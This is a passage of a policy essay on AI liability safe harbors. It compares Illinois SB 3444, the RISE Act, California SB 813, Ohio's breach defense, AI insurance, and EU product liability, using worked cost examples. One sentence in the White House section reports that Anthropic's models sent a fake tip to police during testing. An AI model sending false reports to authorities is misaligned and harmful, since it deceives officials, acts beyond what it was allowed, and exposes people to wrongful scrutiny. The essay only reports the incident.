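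The importance of close surveillance is a problem for regulators who hope that self-reporting will let them inspect less. In a theoretical model, Stafford (2008) finds that promising self-reporters gentler treatment in future leads them to find and fix more accidental violations, but that under reasonable conditions self-reporting can also replace deliberate compliance. Suppose a plant is hiding a violation that would cost it $500,000 if an inspector found it, and has a 20% chance of being inspected this year. If reporting a missing form halves that chance, reporting saves the plant an expected $50,000.

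Self-reporting could suit automated decisions, since an operator's records may contain errors that no victim has noticed. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, argue that one reporting system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, because the threat of fines discourages voluntary reports. They praise the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can offer people who report incidents anonymity and some protection from liability.

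But pilots have a personal reason to want safer flights, whereas a landlord gains little from revealing that its software wrongly rejected tenants. A regulator would therefore need to check for unreported errors. It could examine a random sample of the landlord's decisions and see how many of the errors the landlord had already reported. If the sample contained 30 errors and the landlord had reported only three of them, its reporting program would not deserve protection.

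### Whether meeting a standard should be a complete defense

A compliance defense protects a firm that met a recognized standard, even if its product or decision harmed someone. In 1984 Shavell argued that safety standards and liability can serve different purposes. A minimum standard makes firms take some care even if they have few assets or their victims rarely sue. Liability then leads firms that pose unusual risks to do more than the minimum. Regulators can't easily demand this of each firm because they know less than the firm does about the risk.

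Two hypothetical hospitals use the same AI system to read scans, but one treats harder cases. A basic check of the system's output costs $2 a scan and a thorough check costs $6. The table shows the cost to society per scan, which is the cost of the check plus the remaining expected harm.

| Hospital | No check | Basic check | Thorough check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | $0 + $10 = $10 | $2 + $4 = $6 | $6 + $2 = $8 |
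| Harder cases | $0 + $30 = $30 | $2 + $12 = $14 | $6 + $6 = $12 |

The basic check is best for the first hospital and the thorough check for the second. If the basic check is a complete defense, both hospitals use only that check, and society loses $2 on each of the harder scans. If the basic check is only a legal minimum and the hospitals still pay for the harm they cause, each chooses the right check. Requiring the thorough check everywhere would waste $2 on each ordinary scan.

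This argument holds only if the second hospital expects to pay for more than two thirds of the harm, because the thorough check costs it $4 more than the basic one and prevents $6 of harm. If it expects to pay for less, it would choose the basic check even without a defense. A complete defense would then deprive victims of compensation but wouldn't make the hospital any less careful.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) study firms that are unsure how much care a court will demand. This uncertainty can lead some firms to take too little care, which a regulator can correct by announcing a standard in advance. They find that the standard should be lower when firms also face liability than when they don't. Making such a minimum standard a complete defense would therefore be a mistake, because liability would no longer push firms to take more care than the standard requires. A complete defense makes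 more sense if the standard already demands the right amount of care and fear of mistaken verdicts would otherwise lead firms to take too much.

### Ohio's defense for data breaches

Ohio has applied this kind of defense to cybersecurity since November 2018. It covers tort claims that a business's poor security caused a data breach (Perlov 2019, *Ohio Law Provides Legal Safe Harbor for Compliant Cybersecurity Programs*). Several other states have also passed safe harbors. A company using the defense has to show that its security program conformed to recognized standards (Wilson Elser, *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws That Provide Affirmative Defenses*).

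Customers can still sue for breach of contract or under other statutes despite Ohio's defense, so the legal commentary *Ohio Enacts Unique Safe Harbor to Reduce Data Breach Litigation Risks* suggests that the protection may be of limited value. Connecticut's 2021 law leaves companies more exposed, since it protects them only from punitive damages and victims can still recover their losses. Utah's law protects companies more. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a company there can follow its own reasonable framework and needs only to "reasonably" comply with it.

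Critics expect such laws to weaken security. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* argues that Ohio's law encourages a race to the bottom and denies compensation to victims. Supporters expect companies to adopt better practices to earn the protection. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger.

The effect of Ohio's defense on data security would be difficult to measure. A national company can face lawsuits in many states, so one state's defense may have little effect on how it protects its data. The number of reported breaches could also be misleading, because a company with better monitoring will discover more of them. Researchers could instead scan the public-facing systems of small local businesses for known security flaws, and compare the trend in Ohio with the trend in states without such a law.

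The condition is mainly about procedures, and the company assembles the evidence itself. To qualify in Ohio, it must write a security policy and follow it, and an opposing lawyer can look for proof that it didn't follow the policy. But this scrutiny comes only if someone sues after a breach.

A similar defense for automated decisions would have a further weakness, because there is less experience to show which procedures make an AI system's decisions more accurate. Cybersecurity standards can draw on long experience with measures such as encryption and software updates. A landlord could appoint a responsible manager, document every risk and train its staff, yet still use a score that rejects good tenants. A standard would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone if it also required the landlord to measure errors after deployment and stop using the score when they exceeded a limit.

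### Insurance as a condition

Compulsory insurance gives victims someone who can pay, even when the operator can't. But a policy that covers every loss can make the operator careless, just as a liability shield can. Whether it does depends on the terms the insurer sets.

In the earlier example of the unchecked machine, a $5 check reduces expected harm from $40 to $10 per decision. If the insurer charges the same premium with or without the check, the operator saves nothing by checking. If the insurer can verify the check and charges $10 with it and $40 without it, the $5 check lowers the operator's premium by $30.

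An insurer that can't verify whether the operator checks for errors can use a deductible to make the operator bear part of each loss. As with the damage cap in the same example, checking is worthwhile for the operator if it pays more than about $167 per error. An insurer can also exclude some losses, such as those from using a system for a purpose its developer warned against. The exclusion discourages that use if the operator has enough money to worry about being sued, but otherwise it just leaves victims uncompensated.

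*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* describes inspections, audit rights and coverage conditions as further ways to keep insured firms careful. It also warns that these firms may favor safety measures that are easy to display over ones that reduce harm, and may advertise their insurance as proof of safety.

Careful operators can also subsidize careless ones. If half of an insurer's customers check their machines and it can't tell which, it has to charge everyone at least $25 a decision to cover expected claims. A careful operator then pays $30 a decision, including the check, while a careless one pays $25. The careful operator may therefore drop its insurance or, if insurance is compulsory, drop the check.

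An insurer loses money if it underestimates risk, so it has more reason to assess risk accurately than an auditor whom the firm pays for a favorable report. But the insurer loses money only on claims, and much harm never leads to a claim. If only one victim in 20 sues and wins, the check reduces expected claims by $1.50 a decision, so neither the insurer nor the operator has a financial reason to spend $5 on it.

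For the same reason, requiring insurance in exchange for complete immunity would achieve nothing, since there would be no claims to insure. Insurance is more useful as a condition for a damage cap, because the operator could buy enough cover to pay up to the cap and the insurer would still have a reason to check how the operator used the system.

### Insurers' retreat from AI

Insurers may not be willing to play this role. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies. The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages. Approval allows insurers to exclude AI but doesn't require it, and most existing business policies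 still seem to cover AI.

The main difficulty is that insurers often can't see which AI models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether their stated safety controls exist. CSIS points out that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such controls.

A few insurers offer cover for AI. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself, while Beazley's underwriters ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI. A test of the tool is harder to fake than answers to questions, since a customer can give good answers about a bad system. This specialty cover generally stops at $25 million to $50 million per customer. One faulty model could also produce thousands of claims at once, which would make it hard for an insurer to spread the risk across its customers.

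CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That is plausible where the law or a firm's customers require insurance. Elsewhere, an operator whose policy excludes AI losses bears them in full, which gives it more reason to check its AI if it has enough assets to lose. If lawmakers offered a liability shield only to insured operators while insurers were refusing to cover AI, few operators could qualify, and insurers would largely decide which ones did.

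CSIS proposes bringing insurers back with a national database of AI incidents, a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, and licensed organizations to verify firms' risk controls. The database would help insurers estimate how often AI causes losses. The backstop could make cover easier to buy, but it would weaken insurers' incentive to prevent the largest losses unless they bore a substantial share of them. The verifiers could give insurers the information they lack, but would have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors if AI firms chose and paid them.

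## Safe harbors written for AI

Lawmakers who propose to shield AI firms from liability attach two kinds of condition. A disclosure condition requires a firm to publish information, such as a summary of its safety tests, so a firm can meet it by accurately describing a bad system. A conduct condition requires a firm to take steps such as running the tests or fixing the faults they reveal.

### Four shields compared

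| | Illinois SB 3444 | Federal RISE Act | California SB 813 (March 2025 version) | Texas AI governance act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers whose products licensed professionals use | Anyone sued over a certified system | Developers and operators |
| From what | Liability for mass casualties or at least $1 billion in property damage | Civil claims over AI errors in professional services | Claims for personal injury and property damage | State penalties under the act itself |
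| Conditions | Publish a safety protocol and report, and follow the protocol before release | Publish technical documents and tell professionals about known limits | Hold a private body's certificate when the injury happens | Discover the violation through testing, feedback or review |
| Who verifies them | Nobody until a lawsuit | Nobody until a lawsuit | The private certifier | The attorney general or a court |
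| What forfeits protection | Intent or recklessness | Recklessness, willful misconduct, or harm caused by a late update | Intentional misconduct or loss of the certificate | Failing to discover the violation |
| Status | Stalled in May 2026 | No action since June 2025 | Became law in September 2026 without the shield | In force since January 2026 |

The Texas defense is the only shield in the table that took effect. The act bans a short list of practices, such as building an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A firm can avoid a penalty if it discovers its own violation through testing, outside feedback or following state guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the firm substantially follows a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A firm that follows the framework but doesn't discover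 the violation can't use the defense.

The defense gives firms a reason to look for problems, as the EPA's Audit Policy did, but it protects them from very little. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so the defense doesn't affect lawsuits by victims. A landlord whose screening score has an unintended disparate impact doesn't need the defense, because the landlord hasn't violated the act.

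Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, also covered unintended discrimination. To use its defense, a firm had to cure a violation as well as discover it, and to follow NIST's framework or an equivalent. Lawmakers postponed the law in 2025, before any firm could use the defense. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, other state proposals also offer safe harbors for following the NIST framework, while some would make developers and operators jointly liable.

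### What Illinois SB 3444 would reward

OpenAI supported SB 3444. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* calls this a notable shift for a company that had mostly fought restrictive bills, and reports that critics considered the bill unusually permissive.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would protect developers of large AI models from liability for "critical harms," which kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm has to come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The act covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train or had computing costs above $100 million.

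To qualify, a developer would publish a protocol with high-level summaries of its tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, then publish a report on the results when it releases the model. It could redact trade secrets and other proprietary information. It would also have to follow the protocol before release. This is a conduct condition, but the developer decides what the protocol requires, so a developer that runs nine of ten promised tests could lose its shield while one that promises and runs only three keeps it. The protocol must describe how the developer will watch for harm after release, but the shield doesn't depend on the developer doing so.

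The bill makes it easier for a developer that already has a similar protocol to qualify for the shield. The developer can agree to let a federal agency test its models, though the models don't have to pass, or it can comply with a similar law in another state. California already requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, so the largest firms could probably have obtained the Illinois shield without doing anything new.

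Suppose a developer can run an extra test that costs $2 million and has a 1 in 20 chance of revealing a dangerous flaw. The flaw would cost $10 million to fix, and if the developer leaves it alone, it has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The test and any repair cost $2.5 million on average and prevent $5 million of expected harm, so the test is worth running.

A developer that would have to pay for all the harm runs the test. Under SB 3444, a developer that never promised to run the test can skip it and owe nothing, unless a court decides that skipping it was itself reckless. If the developer runs the test, finds the flaw and releases the model anyway, it probably loses the shield and faces an expected cost of $100 million. It would therefore fix any flaw it found, but it has a financial reason not to run the test.

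Ordinary liability doesn't fully solve this problem either. A developer that can pay no more than $5 billion saves at most $2.5 million on average by running the test, so it may skip the test even without a shield. The argument for SB 3444 is stronger for such firms than for the largest ones, which have more assets to lose if they are held liable.

A shield that applies only above a certain amount of harm, as the bill's does, can penalize a developer for keeping an accident small. Suppose a careless but not reckless developer releases a model that seriously injures 150 people, with damages of $5 million each. Under the bill, the developer owes nothing. If a safeguard had cut the number of victims to 75, the harm would no longer count as critical, and the developer could owe $375 million.

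The requirement that the AI act without meaningful human intervention causes a similar problem. SB 3444 doesn't protect operators, so a power company that lets an AI agent control its equipment has good reason to have engineers review what the agent does. But if their review amounts to meaningful intervention, the developer loses its protection for harm the agent causes, so the developer is legally safer when its customers don't supervise its agents.

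The drafters may not have intended either result. A nearly identical definition appears in the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025, where it specifies the dangers developers must guard against. Limiting that duty to the worst harms is sensible because it spares developers from writing plans for small ones, but a shield with the same limit removes liability where the most is at stake.

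SB 3444 never reached a vote in the full Senate. It missed several deadlines, and on May 22, 2026 the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

### What the RISE Act would reward

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect developers from liability when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. It requires more disclosure than SB 3444. A developer must publish a model card describing the system's training data, performance and limitations. It must also publish a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions the system receives and the guidance for people who rate its answers during training. The developer can redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety and must justify each redaction in writing.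 It must also tell professionals about the system's known failure modes.

These disclosures could make checking much cheaper. Suppose an AI system misreads 40 of 1,000 scans, and half of its errors are in the 100 scans that show a rare fracture. If the disclosures describe this weakness, a doctor can check those 100 scans at $5 each and find 20 errors, at $25 per error. Finding the other 20 would require checking the remaining 900 scans, at $225 per error. Without the disclosures, the doctor has to check every scan or guess which ones to check.

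Hay and Spier found that a developer's liability is unnecessary when the user can pay for the harm and see how safe the product is. The RISE Act also comes closer than SB 3444 to meeting these conditions, because most doctors have malpractice insurance and the disclosures would help them compare products.

The bill requires a developer's model card to be at least as rigorous as those of its industry peers, so vague cards would be enough if every company published them. No auditor or agency has to check whether a system performs as documented, although a developer could be sued for knowing misrepresentation.

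The RISE Act gives a developer that discovers a new and material failure mode 30 days to update its documents. If the developer misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. The bill doesn't require the developer to fix the fault. If a $2 million repair would prevent $5 million of harm, a developer liable for that harm makes the repair, while one protected by the bill can publish a warning instead. The protected developer will still fix the fault if the warning would cost it more than $2 million in sales. But a developer that never looks for the fault avoids the repair, the warning and the lost sales, unless its ignorance is reckless.

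### The professional's side of the RISE Act

*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) presents the bill as clarifying that professionals must still verify an AI system's output. The bill's operative sections don't impose that duty but leave it to existing malpractice law, under which a doctor who ignores the system's published weaknesses would probably look negligent.

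How a state divides damages determines whether the shield would make a doctor more careful. Suppose a patient suffers $1 million of harm and a jury considers the developer 40% at fault. In some states the doctor would owe the whole $1 million and, because of the immunity, could not recover $400,000 from the developer, so the doctor would have more to gain from checking. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the doctor might still owe $600,000. The shield would not change the doctor's incentive, and the patient would go without the other $400,000.

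The bill also gives developers a reason to sell through professionals instead of directly to the public, which is good if the professionals actually check the AI's output. But an online clinic could have one doctor approve 500 AI diagnoses in an eight-hour day, at less than a minute each. The doctor would be liable for the errors but could do little to catch them, much like the person in Elish's moral crumple zone. The bill defines a professional as someone who exercises independent judgment when using tools, so a patient could argue that this doctor doesn't qualify. But a court might read the definition as a description of the profession, and then the doctor's signature would be enough to protect the developer.

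AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it by then.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

The March 2025 version of SB 813 set a more demanding condition by requiring certification that an AI system's developer had taken "heightened care." Private organizations approved by the state attorney general would have audited the systems and issued the certificates. If a certified system injured someone, the certificate would have been a complete defense except against claims of intentional misconduct.

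The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of this version, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), noted that the defense would have covered operators as well as developers. In its example, a company buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. When one of them kills a pedestrian, the family can sue neither the company nor the developer.

The committee also argued that operators would avoid examining certified systems so that nobody could show they had caused harm intentionally. This conflicts with the committee's own example, in which the company knows about the danger and still keeps its protection. If knowing about a danger doesn't forfeit the defense, operators have no legal reason to avoid examining their systems, but they also have no legal reason to examine them, which is still a problem.

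The certifiers would have had weak incentives too. They would have competed for developers' business, much like the auditors in Gujarat before the reform, and each would have audited its own independence. Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the complete defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. Someone suing for negligence already has to present evidence of carelessness, so the presumption would have given developers very little. It also would not have helped them against a strict liability claim, which does not depend on whether the developer took care.

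Later versions dropped even the presumption. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). By 2028, a state agency will start choosing and regulating organizations that assess AI risks, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The digest lists no protection from lawsuits. A developer could still tell a jury that an approved organization had assessed its system, and the jury could decide how much weight to give that.

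### The case for shielding AI firms

Supporters of AI safe harbors say unclear liability slows useful adoption. The RISE Act's findings make this claim about professional services, and a group of academics who supported SB 813 argued that legal clarity would help AI spread. This is plausible, since a hospital may hesitate to buy a system if it is unclear who would pay for the system's mistakes. But the RISE Act's findings cite no evidence of how much adoption this uncertainty prevents.

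Another limitation is that the RISE Act would protect developers rather than the doctors who decide whether to use AI. In Dai and Singh's model, doctors avoid AI in difficult cases because they fear their own liability. The bill would leave that liability in place and could even increase doctors' share of the damages. It might still encourage adoption by making AI products cheaper or persuading developers to sell them for medical use at all.

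A related argument is that juries may punish careful developers by mistake, and that this risk would lead developers to withhold good products or take excessive precautions. The Consumer Attorneys of California answered that courts can already count compliance with a good standard in a defendant's favor, so a complete defense matters only when the standard is bad. This overlooks the value of certainty, since a developer can't be sure before release that a jury will agree the standard was good. But a shield that depends on whether the developer was reckless doesn't offer much certainty either, because the two sides can still litigate what the developer knew.

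The strongest argument for the RISE Act is that, in return for the liability shield, the public would get information about AI systems' hidden instructions and failure modes that a doctor could use. Outsiders know little about how these systems work. SB 3444 offered the public much less, and recent events suggest that states can get safety disclosures without granting a shield.

Illinois legislators passed a different bill, SB 315, in the same session in which SB 3444 stalled. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks and to hire independent auditors every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). OpenAI supported this bill too, as did the AI developer Anthropic. SB 315 gives victims no new right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances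 frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, but it doesn't remove any existing right.

### The case against

Opponents of the original SB 813 worried most about lost deterrence. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute said a developer under commercial pressure could recklessly cut corners and still escape liability. SB 3444 and the RISE Act partly meet this objection by excluding reckless conduct from their liability shields. They still shield developers from liability for ordinary carelessness, which is probably a more common cause of accidents than recklessness.

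The Judiciary Committee compared SB 813 with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have set a minimum standard for developers of powerful models, while SB 813's certificate would have worked as a maximum, like the complete defense in the earlier example of two hospitals.

TechNet, an industry trade association, opposed SB 813 partly because it feared that academic certifiers would emphasize public disclosures and overlook internal testing and safeguards. This concern applies more strongly to SB 3444, which requires little besides disclosures.

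However, a shield that depends on a company's conduct requires someone who can verify that conduct. In a letter about another California bill, TechNet and other business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent." If they are right, a shield that depends on an audit would for now either protect almost nobody or rely on auditors who aren't ready. The 2026 California law sets up the auditing organizations without attaching a shield, which would let lawmakers see how accurate the audits are before deciding whether to give them legal weight.

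The hardest objection to answer is that safe harbors leave victims uncompensated. Even if the lives saved by faster adoption outweigh the losses of people who can't sue, as supporters could argue, those who benefit could still compensate those who are harmed, much as the federal government compensated people injured by the swine flu vaccine. Neither SB 3444 nor the RISE Act includes a compensation fund.

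### Preemption as a hidden shield

A law can shield AI firms without mentioning liability. Opponents of a proposal to stop states from regulating AI pointed out that the Supreme Court has treated product liability and other common-law claims as a form of regulation. According to a document from the Senate Commerce Committee, the proposal would therefore block wrongful-death suits over self-driving cars and medical AI, even when the harm was easy to avoid. If courts accepted that reading, the firms would be nearly immune from state-law claims without having to do anything in return.

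Lawmakers can avoid this by specifying which claims survive. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would keep common-law and product liability claims, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). It would also require large developers, whether or not they wanted protection, to have licensed outside organizations verify their compliance twice a year, with civil penalties for violations.

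### The White House and incident reports

In November 2026 the White House suggested protecting AI companies from regulatory action rather than from victims' claims. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that President Trump's AI task force asked federal agencies to cap regulatory liability for 12 months or longer so that AI companies would report serious security incidents. Officials reportedly said the usual thresholds for regulatory action might be outdated and could discourage firms from sharing information. The account comes from one unnamed official who described a closed meeting, so the details are uncertain.

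The most important detail is who would get the cap. 金融界 describes a general limit, while Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes one for companies that report critical incidents. Suppose an incident carries a $10 million fine, and regulators have a 20% chance of discovering it if the firm stays silent. Silence then costs the firm $2 million on average, and reporting costs $10 million. If agencies cap every fine at $1 million, silence costs $200,000 on average and reporting costs $1 million, so the firm still stays silent. If only firms that report get the cap, reporting costs $1 million and silence still costs $2 million on average, so the firm reports.

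Even the better-designed cap weakens a firm's reason to prevent an incident, because it halves the firm's expected loss from one, from $2 million to $1 million. That may be worthwhile if other firms can use the report to avoid the same mistake. A limit on regulators' penalties also leaves victims free to sue, so it would harm them less than SB 3444 or the RISE Act would.

A month earlier, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, the task force had warned AI companies that it would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate fixes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The two messages could work together, because leniency for reporting is worth more to a firm that expects to be penalized for staying silent.

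### Proposals to expand liability

The administration has said it prefers existing liability law to new AI rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. But existing law may not always make them liable. Stanciuc reports that the main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it and leave no one liable. Such a gap has the same effect on incentives as unconditional immunity.

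Several proposals would close it. In October 2026 the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan announced a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to Stanciuc, the act would hold developers responsible for harm done by their AI agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue.

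Strict liability of this kind would make developers take into account the harm that careful design fails to prevent. It would also remove the advantage of not looking for flaws, since a developer would pay for a flaw whether or not it knew about it. But operators might stop checking, as they did in De Chiara and colleagues' example when only the developer paid. The law can preserve operators' incentive to check by leaving careless ones liable too, or by letting the developer recover part of the damages from them.

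Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower bill. Stanciuc says it would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would also cover operators and include criminal penalties. Hawley's support for new AI rules conflicts with the position of the White House and many other Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

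The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would apply product liability law to AI systems nationwide. Victims, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*. The bill also shields operators by letting them ask a court to be dismissed from a case if the developer is available and solvent, though they could be liable for misusing or modifying a system, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

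That condition fixes one defect of HUD's proposed third-party defense, under which a rejected tenant might have had nobody to sue. But it doesn't give operators a reason to check the system, because dismissal depends on the developer's finances, not the operator's care. A hospital that never reviewed the AI's output could qualify for dismissal as easily as one that reviewed every scan, although its patients might still have a malpractice claim.

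A 2025 California law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law mainly ensures that operators can't improve their legal position by delegating decisions more fully to AI. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault.

### The European Union's product liability rules

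The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is strictly liable if a defect in the software kills or injures someone, damages their property or destroys their personal data.

Like the RISE Act, the directive gives manufacturers a reason to disclose information, but it works through court orders. An injured person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The manufacturer discloses to avoid losing the case, and the victim keeps the right to compensation. But this disclosure comes only after someone is hurt, whereas a model card could help a doctor avoid the injury.

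Under the directive, a manufacturer that still controls its software after a sale can be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. This gives it a reason to keep looking for faults after release, which SB 3444 would not do.

The directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so someone like Mary Louis, who had to rent a more expensive apartment after a low screening score, would have to rely on other laws. The directive therefore gives developers of medical AI, whose errors can injure people, a stronger reason to check their systems than it gives developers of tenant scores.
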